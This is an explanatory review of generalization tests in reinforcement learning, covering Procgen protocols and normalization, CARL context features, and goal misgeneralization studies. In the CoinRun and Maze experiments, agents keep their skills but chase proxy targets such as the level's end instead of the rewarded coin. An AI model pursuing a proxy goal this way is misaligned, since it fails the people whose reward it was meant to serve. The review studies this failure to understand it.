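The generalization test has a hard mode, in which the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and an easy mode, in which it trains on 200 levels for 25 million. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training PPO on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor in hard mode and 3 in easy mode. Training once on each of the 16 games therefore takes about 384 hours in hard mode and 48 in easy mode, which probably explains much of easy mode's appeal.

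Both versions draw test levels from the generator's full distribution, which includes the training levels. The overlap hardly matters. If Procgen has as many seeds as the $2^{32}$ reported for the original CoinRun, a random test seed has about one chance in 8.6 million of being among 500 training seeds. Cobbe and colleagues call the test levels "held out" elsewhere in the paper, and some later researchers explicitly exclude the training seeds.

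The choice of training levels may matter more. OpenAI's training code supplies the same 500 levels that the paper used whenever a user asks for 500, unless the user changes the starting seed. This makes results easier to compare between papers, but if every run uses the same levels, the spread between runs reflects only the randomness of training and leaves out the variation from drawing an easy or unusual set. The original CoinRun experiment captured that variation by drawing new sets for each repetition.

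### From 100 to 100,000 levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to see how many levels the new games require. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, with four runs per setting. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that agents in all the games needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they could generalize to new ones. The researchers chose the 500-level protocol because it lies near that threshold. A large gap is therefore expected under this protocol, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

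In many games, the return on the training levels also rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. This is surprising, because training accuracy in image classification usually falls as the training set grows. The earlier study had found the same pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level. After 2 billion steps, the average training return was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unbounded set. The return on unseen levels rose consistently as the number of training levels increased, from 2.2 to 15.9.

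Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels vary in difficulty, even in hard mode. A general skill learned on an easy level can earn the agent its first reward on a harder one, while a memorized solution helps only on its own level. This could also explain the dip in CoinRun-Platforms, if 1,600 levels are too many to memorize well but too few to teach skills that carry over to other levels.

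Another of their experiments fits this explanation. For each of eight games, they trained PPO on a single hard level where a random agent would almost never find a reward. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight. Agents evidently depend on other levels for their first successes, but the experiment removes both easy levels and variety, so it can't separate their effects. Training on a large set of only hard levels would do so, but neither paper reports such a test.

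### What the agents memorized

Cobbe and colleagues took the restriction on training levels to an extreme by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels. These agents failed when the levels came in random order. The experiment used easy mode to make training more tractable. One episode could include many levels, so returns from this experiment can't be compared directly with those from the experiment that used 100 to 100,000 levels.

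These PPO agents had no memory of earlier screens, so they could not replay a stored list of moves, but they could learn which action to take on each familiar screen. In Procgen's deterministic games, the same actions on the same level always have the same result, so a successful route leads through the same screens each time.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of memorization in Procgen agents. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return, and the two often share most of a network. Garcin and colleagues estimated how much information the network's internal representation of a screen contains about which training level it came from. When they gave the actor and critic separate networks, this information fell by 20 percent in the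 actor and rose by 35 percent in the critic. Scores improved on both training and unseen levels.

The paper connects this measurement to the generalization gap with an upper bound:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{full}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here $R_{\text{full}}$ is the return on the full distribution, $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and returns lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. Garcin and colleagues describe $I(Z_A; L)$ as the information in the actor's representation about the current level's identity, but the bound cannot hold under that reading. Identifying one level among 10,000 takes at most $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats. For returns between 0 and 1, $D$ is 2, and the bound would limit the gap to about 0.09. An agent that had memorized all 10,000 levels and failed on all others would have a gap of 1. The theorem behind the bound requires the information that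 the trained policy carries about the whole training set, which can be far larger. This problem doesn't affect the measured changes of 20 and 35 percent.

### Larger networks

Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen to test how network size affects generalization, since larger networks have more room to memorize and might generalize worse. They trained Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN, the latter at its standard width and at two and four times that width. The number of parameters grows with roughly the square of the width, so the widest IMPALA-CNN has about 16 times as many as the standard one. The researchers lowered the learning rate for wider networks and kept the other settings the same.

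Larger networks learned faster on the full distribution of levels and did better on unseen levels after training on 500 levels. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, although it had solved 90 percent of levels in the original CoinRun when trained on an unbounded set. Garcin and colleagues found that separate actor and critic networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so size is not the only factor.

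### Normalized returns and misleading gaps

A perfect CoinRun episode earns 10 points, while a very good StarPilot episode earns about 64, so a plain average over games would give StarPilot far too much weight. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale the return $R$ in each game before averaging:

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report that PPO averaged 9.4 on CoinRun's training levels and 8.6 on test levels after 25 million steps. With the easy-mode constants 5 and 10, the normalized returns are

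$$\frac{9.4 - 5}{10 - 5} = 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8.6 - 5}{10 - 5} = 0.72$$

The raw gap of 0.8 points is 8 percent of the maximum score, but the normalized gap is 0.16, because normalization starts the scale at 5 instead of 0. In StarPilot, the same 0.8 points would be a normalized gap of only 0.013.

Cobbe and colleagues set $R_{min}$ by training an agent that could not see the screen. Even a blind agent can learn which buttons tend to work, so its return differs from that of a random policy. In CoinRun the blind agent earns 5 points, so it reaches the coin on about half the levels. This makes the two-thirds success rate after training on 100 levels less impressive, although the two versions of the game are not identical.

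The upper constant is the highest possible score in CoinRun and Maze, and an average of the best achievable scores over many levels in CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. For StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum is unclear, the researchers used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps. A normalized return of 1 therefore means perfect play in Maze, but in StarPilot it means only that an agent scored as well as the PPO agent did after that training.

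*Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) still uses 5 and 10 to normalize CoinRun returns, but describes them as the minimum and maximum achievable rewards. An agent that dies before reaching the coin earns 0, so 5 is not the minimum. With these values, an agent that averages 4 points has a normalized return of −0.2.

Normalization does not make a small gap easier to interpret. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that EDE, a method that encourages exploration, averaged 6.6 on CoinRun's training levels and 6.7 on its test levels. PPO did have a gap, but its normalized test return was 0.72, more than twice EDE's 0.34. EDE had no gap because it learned so little from the training levels. It also failed to train in some other games, although in several it learned faster than the alternatives.

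The gap between training and test returns can be strongly negative. For Prioritized Level Replay, which chooses levels for the agent to repeat, Raileanu and Fergus list a CoinRun return of 5.4 on training levels and 8.8 on test levels. The most likely reason is that the training average comes from the levels the method chose to replay, many of which the agent was still failing. To measure the gap properly, experimenters must weight all training levels equally.

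### The protocols in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use both versions of the test, though often with changes that affect comparisons. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the easy version closely, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and the original normalization. Its method has a mean normalized test return of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for PPO. PPO is the paper's only baseline on Procgen, and a fairly weak one. In 2021, for example, Raileanu and Fergus had already raised the test return in BigFish from PPO's 3.7 to 18.5.

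*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also trains on 200 levels and tests on the rest, but its agents learn from one million recorded steps per game instead of playing 25 million steps themselves. If they score lower than PPO does under the usual protocol, the reason could be that they had less experience rather than that they generalize worse.

The 500-level hard version also remains in use. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses it for four of the games. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for eight and, to save time, trains for 50 million steps instead of the usual 200 million. Its results can be used to compare methods within the paper, but not with results from 200 million steps, because both the return and the generalization gap can change as training continues.

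*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains and scores its agent on the same 200 Procgen levels. It permanently assigns one level to each of 200 parallel copies of a game, half of them easy and half hard. Every 500,000 steps, the agent plays each level once, and its score is the average. The paper states clearly that these are training levels. The scores measure how well an agent learns these levels, so an agent that had memorized all of them could get a perfect score.

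## Tests that change the levels after training

The limited-level and full-distribution protocols use the same generator for training and test levels, so a high score shows that an agent can play new levels of the kind it trained on. But some features stay the same in every level a generator makes, and testing on new seeds does not measure how the agent would perform if those features changed. Several groups have therefore changed the generator after training or tested agents on levels from another source.

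### What new seeds can reveal

Training and test levels generated from random seeds are independent draws from one distribution, so a systematic gap between training and test performance appears only when training has fitted the policy to particular levels. An agent can exploit a feature that every level shares without widening this gap, because the test levels have that feature too.

CoinRun always places the coin at the right end of the level during training. Testing on levels from new seeds therefore can't distinguish a policy that heads for the coin from one that heads for the right end, if both run and jump equally well.

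A few exceptions would barely help. If B does worse than A only on a share $\varepsilon$ of levels, and returns span a range of width $D$, then

$$R(A) - R(B) \le \varepsilon D$$

If the coin were elsewhere on 2 percent of levels and reaching it earned a reward of 10, B would lose an average of at most 0.2 points per episode, or 0.04 after normalization with the easy-mode constants. Its gap would still be about zero, because such levels are equally common in training and in the test.

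In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) warned early on that an agent trained on generated levels may overfit to the generator's distribution instead of to single levels.

The same paper also shows why tests on new levels are still worth running. Agents that trained on a single hand-made level of a dungeon game scored 6.97 out of 8 on it. On the other four hand-made levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, no better than random play.

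A generator that can produce many different levels also makes it unlikely that an agent has seen a test level before. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can produce about $10^{8}$ levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. An agent that trains for 100 million steps could meet at most $10^{8}$ levels, even if each lasted a single step. Almost every difficult test level therefore has an arrangement of walls, enemies and keys that the agent has never faced, so the agent cannot succeed by recalling a route.

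An agent that passes a test on new seeds has learned something it can apply to unfamiliar layouts, rather than only memorizing levels. But the test cannot show which rule the agent has learned when several rules work on every level the generator makes. A larger generator does not solve this, because if the coin is at the far right in all $10^{24}$ levels, they distinguish policy A from policy B no better than 200 levels would.

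### Harder levels and levels made by people

Justesen and colleagues wrote level generators for four games in the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of more than 160 simple grid games. In Zelda, the player carries a key to a door while fighting or avoiding enemies. In Solarfox, the player collects gems under fire, and in Boulderdash, under falling boulders. Frogs is a version of *Frogger*. Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Raising it adds enemies or objects to collect, complicates the layout and, in Frogs and Boulderdash, enlarges the playable area.

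The agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method like PPO, and played a new level in every episode. Some always trained at difficulty 1. Others started at difficulty 0, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers then tested all the agents on generated levels and on the framework's five human-designed levels for each game. The table shows average scores on generated levels of difficulty 1 and on the human-designed levels, along with the scores of random play and the highest possible scores.

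| Game and training | Generated levels | Random play | Maximum | Human-designed levels | Random play | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda, difficulty 1 | 4.38 | 0.22 | 6.87 | 1.39 | 0.09 | 8.40 |
| Zelda, adaptive | 4.51 | 0.22 | 6.87 | 2.41 | 0.09 | 8.40 |
| Solarfox, difficulty 1 | 32.43 | −4.55 | 51.83 | 28.39 | −2.51 | 46.00 |
| Frogs, adaptive | 0.57 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
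| Boulderdash, difficulty 1 | 8.32 | 3.71 | 29.80 | 6.97 | 2.05 | 50.00 |

The Solarfox agent earned about 62 percent of the maximum score on both generated and human-designed levels, though this result comes from a single training run. The Zelda agents trained at difficulty 1 fell from 64 percent of the maximum on generated levels to 17 percent on human-designed ones. The Frogs agents won 57 percent of their games on generated levels and none on human-designed ones. Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer to human-designed levels depends heavily on how the generator works.

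The Frogs result is the hardest to interpret because the study did not train any agent on the human-designed Frogs levels. Those levels may be too hard for A2C, which in earlier work had learned nothing from a single Frogs level in a million steps. In Zelda, agents trained on four of the human-designed levels averaged between 6.95 and 8.17 on those levels. A2C can therefore learn such levels, and the other agents scored low at least partly because the levels were unfamiliar.

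Those agents did better on the fifth human-designed level than agents trained on unlimited generated levels. They averaged 1.91, compared with 0.88 for the adaptive schedule and −0.29 for training at difficulty 1, although they had trained for 60 million steps rather than 100 million. On generated levels they did worse, scoring 2.37 compared with about 4.4 for the others. One test level is weak evidence, but it suggests that the choice of test levels can determine which training method appears to generalize better.

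Changing the difficulty lowered scores less, as long as the agents had trained at close to the tested difficulty. Zelda agents trained only at difficulty 0.5 averaged 4.00 on levels of difficulty 1, slightly below the 4.38 averaged by agents trained at difficulty 1 for two-thirds longer. In Boulderdash, the adaptive schedule stalled at a difficulty of about 0.2 because the agents stopped winning. These agents scored 4.86 at difficulty 1, only slightly better than random play.

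Human-designed levels differ from generated ones in many ways at once, so a drop in score can't be traced to any one difference. Changing a single feature of the levels makes it possible to test whether that feature causes a drop.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. They then changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random reachable spot. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because a similar network had closed its generalization gap with about 8,000 levels in the original CoinRun experiment.

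Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward specified. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts incoherently.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. The first treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The second treats it as the output of a "device" $d$, a policy that no goal has shaped:

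$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the changed environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The researchers checked the definition with scripted paths on a 20 by 20 grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it reached a memorized route. The calculation is intractable for a game like CoinRun, so the claim about the trained agents rests on their behavior.

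An agent that runs to the end of a level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the predictions of the critic, the part of the network that estimates the return, peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the return with the wall.

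In Procgen's Maze, the cheese is normally placed at random. Langosco and colleagues always put it in the upper right corner during training, then placed it randomly again for the test. The agents still went to the corner. The researchers had to add this shortcut to Maze, whereas CoinRun's was part of the published game.

Agents can learn a shortcut even if it doesn't work perfectly in training. In a game adapted from Heist, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display.

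In another Maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Training had given them no way to know whether color or shape mattered, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the result is misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agents to seek lines. The test measures which of two equally successful rules the network and training method tend to produce.

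### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in the test, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that ignored the coin in that 2 percent would lose at most 0.2 points per episode on average, so a difference that would barely show in an ordinary test score was enough to change the agents' behavior.

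Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the CoinRun result with another algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, averaging over 10 training runs. They varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels with a misplaced coin. Spreading the coins uniformly over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agents to learn to collect coins anywhere in a level. So neither the failure nor its remedy depends on PPO.

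Maze agents needed more variation in training than CoinRun agents did. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area around the corner in which the cheese could appear during training. The agents got better at mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept relying on its location until the area was quite large. This is likely because a maze agent that reaches the correct corner is already close to the cheese, while a CoinRun agent can jump over a slightly displaced coin and lose the whole reward.

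These remedies worked because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation, since many features stay fixed throughout any training. They also concede that many of their examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization and so provide little evidence of how common it is. They propose measuring what proportion of the features fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when a test varies them. That experiment would be straightforward with a generator that has explicit parameters, and it would give a better idea than any single failure of how far to trust an ordinary test on new seeds.

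### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it on some levels. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that such an agent, a standard one trained on 100,000 ordinary levels, collected the coin on 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. On its own, that figure might suggest that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

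Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a scripted agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. The scripted agent collected the coin on 55.50 percent of the levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With so many levels, this difference is more than ten times its standard error, so chance in the choice of levels does not explain it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, which lets it travel farther and bump into more coins. In one of their examples, the trained agent jumps against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

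To hold this skill constant, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the same trained agent again. Its reward hardly changed, so it had been collecting the coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent collects the coin by accident, but Armstrong and colleagues report that the two papers' results are not directly comparable because the baselines differ.

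Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to promote ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. ACE gathered images from 50 of the altered levels and formed two hypotheses about the reward, and a person chose between them. After further training on altered levels without access to the true reward, the ACE agent collected the coin on 71.70 percent of them. The standard agent had not seen altered levels before its test, so only its result is zero-shot. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the score of an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, which would show how much room for improvement remains.

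### Separating backgrounds from layouts

A Procgen seed changes both the artwork and the layout. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ko and Ok (2022) modified the games so that they could change the artwork and the layout separately. They trained PPO on 200 easy levels that all had the same background and, in some games, the same wall style or character color. They then tested it on the same 200 layouts with new backgrounds, and on new layouts with the same background. The table gives the average returns over five runs. For comparison, it also includes the return of Cobbe and colleagues' blind agent in the ordinary easy mode.

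| Game | Training levels | New backgrounds | New layouts | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 | 11.14 | 2 |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 | 8.64 | 5 |
| FruitBot | 30.20 | 11.78 | 28.26 | −1.5 |
| Heist | 8.82 | 4.79 | 4.07 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 8.97 | 3.30 | 7.38 | 3 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 | 6.80 | 5 |
| Ninja | 9.74 | 3.56 | 8.56 | 3.5 |
| BigFish | 13.89 | 3.40 | 7.16 | 1 |
| Chaser | 5.49 | 0.91 | 4.54 | 0.5 |
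| Dodgeball | 7.76 | 2.17 | 3.78 | 1.5 |
| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.99 | 4.5 |

New backgrounds reduce returns more than new layouts do in every game except Heist and Plunder. With Procgen's usual normalization, the average return over the 11 games falls from 0.69 on the training levels to 0.45 on new layouts and 0.11 on new backgrounds. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, an agent facing a new background does about as well as one that cannot see the screen. The layouts behind these new backgrounds are the same as in training, so the agent could finish them by repeating its earlier actions if it recognized them.

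This failure differs from the one in CoinRun with a moved coin, where the agents kept playing competently but missed the reward. Here, a change unrelated to the task seems to leave the agents unable to play at all.

Agents trained on a single background lose so much return on new backgrounds because their training lacks variety. For Climber, Ko and Ok also trained agents on the ordinary easy mode, which uses a set of backgrounds. These agents averaged 8.50 on their training levels, 6.92 on new backgrounds from another game family and 5.45 on new layouts. Their return fell about half as much on a new background as on a new layout. For agents trained on one background, the drop on a new background had been about nine times the drop on a new layout. The variety also lowered the return on the training levels after 25 million steps, from 12.31 with a single background to 8.50.

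Ordinary Procgen tests use backgrounds from the same set as the training levels. An agent trained on 200 levels has probably seen most of the backgrounds, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar artwork.

Testing new backgrounds and new layouts separately in Procgen also shows that a training method can improve one kind of generalization and not the other. Ko and Ok taught trained agents to respond to recolored screens as they had to the originals. Over seven games, these agents' average return was 2.11 times that of plain PPO on new backgrounds but 0.87 times on new layouts. In six games, agents trained on randomly cropped screens earned 1.80 times PPO's return on new layouts but 0.94 times on new backgrounds. Cropping also raised the training return by a quarter, so some of its gain on new layouts probably comes from better learning in general.

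### Secret games made by hand

Once researchers publish an altered generator, others can train on its levels, and the alteration is no longer new to their agents. Test designers can instead write tasks by hand, as XLand's designers did, or write whole games and keep them secret. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark for general AI models, uses interactive games made by hand, without a procedural generator. The foundation computes verified scores on games it keeps private.

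People can solve all of these games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that this model scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which manages its context using features that OpenAI designed. The standard-harness score is the fairer comparison with the March score, and it still shows that frontier models went from almost complete failure to substantial success within six months.

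The rise has at least two possible explanations. Models may have become better at working out unfamiliar games of any kind, or their developers may have learned what this benchmark's games are like and prepared models for them. Keeping the games secret does not rule out the second explanation, because a developer who knows the format can build similar games and train on those. Like a held-out seed, a secret game prevents a model from memorizing the answer but not from exploiting a regularity that all the games share.

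## Benchmarks that expose the parameters behind each level

Langosco and colleagues had to modify CoinRun to move the coin, and Ko and Ok had to modify Procgen to change the backgrounds while keeping the layouts. In some other suites, an experimenter can make such changes by setting a parameter.

Kirk and colleagues argue that suites controlled only by a seed are poorly suited to studying generalization. An experimenter who can vary only the number of training levels can't tell whether a low test score came from, say, extra enemies or a longer route. To find out, someone must label the generated levels or rewrite the generator to record each level's parameters. Letting the experimenter set those parameters often takes even more work. The experimenter also can't easily confirm that a test level combines features in a way that never occurred in training.

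Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *CARL*, arguing that generated games mostly test representation learning, the ability to extract useful information from raw observations. A Procgen maze shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so an agent that reads the screen correctly has all the information it needs. The results with new backgrounds fit this argument, because agents failed on layouts they had already practiced. The results with the moved coin fit it less well, because those agents saw well enough to avoid obstacles.

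As a compromise, Kirk and colleagues recommend environments in which the experimenter controls the main features and a random generator fills in the rest, as in Obstacle Tower and MiniHack. They consider some random generation necessary for enough variety, especially in layouts. Of the 21 environments in their survey that use seeds, 10 also offer some direct control. They also want researchers to report separate scores for different kinds of change, because a single average does little to help someone choose a method for a particular problem.

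The drawback of this compromise is that the test can vary only the features its designer thought to make into parameters. A designer who assumed that a coin belongs at the end of a level would have had no reason to add a parameter for its position.

### Changing the physics of six standard tasks

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, built from six standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the experimenter can change the strength of the push and the length and mass of the pole. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and the experimenter can change its power, the density of its torso and the friction at its joints. The reward rules stay the same when these parameters change.

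Each task has three versions. The deterministic version keeps every parameter at its default. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around the default at the start of every episode. The extreme version draws each parameter from two further intervals, one below and one above the interval in the random version. An agent that trains on the random version and is tested on the extreme version must extrapolate on every parameter at once. With three parameters, the extreme settings fill eight separate boxes beyond the corners of the training range. If the agent fails there, we can't tell which parameter caused the failure, because no test moves the pole's length outside the training range while keeping its mass inside.

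Packer and colleagues found that extrapolation was harder than interpolation. PPO and A2C, which have no special way to handle changing physics, interpolated successfully. So did versions that used EPOpt, a method that trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns to make the agent more robust.

### One agent and two parameters

A simple calculation shows how the same agent can succeed at interpolation and fail at extrapolation. Suppose a cart must return to a mark on a track. At each decision, the agent sets the cart's speed in proportion to its distance $x$ from the mark. The motor has strength $f$, and the next decision comes after an interval $\Delta$. If the agent has learned to multiply the distance by 1.5, then

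$$x_{t+1} = (1 - 1.5 f\Delta)\, x_t$$

The cart closes in on the mark only if $f\Delta$ is below 4/3. Above that value, it overshoots by more each time.

Suppose $f$ and $\Delta$ each vary from 0.5 to 1 during training. Their product never exceeds 1, so the agent succeeds on all training levels and on every new seed from the same ranges. The table shows what happens when the cart starts one meter from the mark.

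| Test | $f$ | $\Delta$ | Multiplier per decision | Distance after 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.156 | Under 0.001 m |
| Much stronger motor, short interval | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | Under 0.001 m |
| Stronger motor | 1.25 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.26 m |
| Longer interval | 1 | 1.25 | −0.875 | 0.26 m |
| Stronger motor and longer interval | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.344 | 19.2 m |

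The agent copes, though slowly, when only one parameter rises to 1.25, but it ends up 19 meters away when both do. A benchmark that changed one parameter at a time up to this value would miss the failure. The agent does very well with a motor strength of 1.5 and a short interval, although that strength is farther outside the training range than the 1.25 in the failed test. A report that an agent "fails at extrapolation" is therefore incomplete without the parameters that changed and the direction and size of each change.

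### CARL's context features

CARL, which Benjamins and colleagues have since expanded, gives each environment a list of context features, each with a type, a default value and, in most cases, a permitted range. In CartPole, for example, the pole's length defaults to 0.5 and can range from 0.05 to 5. The experimenter chooses a distribution for the features that should vary, leaves the others at their defaults, and decides whether the agent sees the context. The simplest way to show the agent the context is to add the feature values to its observation.

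*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) describes the expanded version, which has 20 environments, including control tasks, walking robots, *Super Mario* levels and the design of RNA molecules. The paper reports 145 context features, 91 percent of them continuous, but its appendix lists 191. The difference would arise if the count included only one of the four environments from the DeepMind Control Suite.

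Benjamins and colleagues report that 99 percent of CARL's features affect the dynamics and 4 percent affect the reward. The first figure must include features that set only the starting state, such as the pendulum's maximum starting angle, because the four simplest control tasks alone have 12 of these. CARL still concentrates on changes in physics, which relatively few of the suites in Kirk and colleagues' survey offer, and is much less useful for testing generalization to new goals.

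The first experiment used Pendulum, in which the agent applies a turning force to swing a rod upright and keep it there. The agent trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, with every feature at its default, and was then tested with one feature at a time set to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the maximum starting angle or starting speed made little difference, but the agent did poorly on several settings of gravity, rod length, maximum speed and time-step length. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its default and became abruptly easier above that. Very small and very large rod lengths were both hard, with a gradual change between them.

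Testing 22 values for each of Pendulum's seven features takes 154 settings if only one feature varies at a time. Testing every combination would take about 2.5 billion, so researchers must choose which interactions to examine.

Some of the poor results may have nothing to do with generalization. At each step of length $\Delta t$, the simulation changes the rod's angular velocity $\dot\theta$ at the rate

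$$\frac{\dot\theta_{k+1} - \dot\theta_k}{\Delta t} = \frac{3g\sin\theta_k}{2l} + \frac{3u_k}{ml^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the rod's angle from upright, $g$ is gravity, $l$ and $m$ are the rod's length and mass, and $u_k$ is the agent's turning force. Holding the rod level requires the two terms on the right to cancel, which takes a force of $mgl/2$. A rod 2.2 times as long needs 2.2 times the force. If the motor is no stronger, the task is harder even for an agent that has practiced with that rod. Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge that some settings lower the best achievable return or even make the task impossible.

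### Comparing a general agent with specialists

To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Benjamins and colleagues propose the optimality gap, which compares a policy with the best possible policy for each context:

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right]$$

Here $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of the policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the highest possible return there. If a context is hard for every policy, both returns fall and the difference between them need not grow. The highest possible return is usually unknown, so the researchers estimate it by training a specialist policy on each context. The specialist may not be optimal, in which case the estimate is too low.

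One CartPole experiment used 64 pole lengths drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75. A general agent trained on all 64 in turn without being told the length, while 64 specialists each trained on one. The general agent's mean and median returns were at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it completed about 40 percent fewer episodes. The gap was smaller in Pendulum, with rods 1 to 2.2 times the default length.

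All the tests used contexts from training, so the gap cannot come from unfamiliar poles. The general agent may have lacked information it needed, or it may have had less practice with each pole. If every agent trained for the same number of steps, each specialist had 64 times as much practice with its own pole. Training a general agent that can observe the pole's length would help separate these explanations.

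### When it helps to show the agent its context

Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone cannot be optimal in two contexts that require different actions in the same state. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 10 and the right button a reward of 1 in one context, and the rewards are swapped in the other. If the contexts are equally common and look identical, every policy averages 5.5, including one that presses buttons at random. A policy given the context as input can get 10 every time.

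The agent doesn't need to be told the context if it can infer it from what it observes. In a Procgen maze, the layout is on the screen, so knowing the seed should add nothing. In the cart example, an agent with memory could calculate $f\Delta$ from the result of its first move. It could then choose a multiplier of $1/(f\Delta)$ and reach the mark on the next move, with any motor and any interval.

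Learning to infer the context is harder in practice. Packer and colleagues tested RL², which gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes so that it can adapt to the physics. With the same amount of training, it performed worse than simpler agents that did not try to identify the physics. For interpolation, a cautious policy that worked reasonably well everywhere was enough.

Showing the context to the agent has had mixed results in CARL. Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that saw all the context features, only the feature that varied, or none. In a walking task with varying viscosity, both informed agents learned faster and more reliably than the uninformed one and reached a higher final return. On 200 test contexts, the uninformed agent failed more often, and only the agent shown the varying feature alone avoided a large drop in performance. The paper gives the viscosity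 as 1 to 2.5 times the default but lists the default as 0.00, so it is unclear how much the physics varied.

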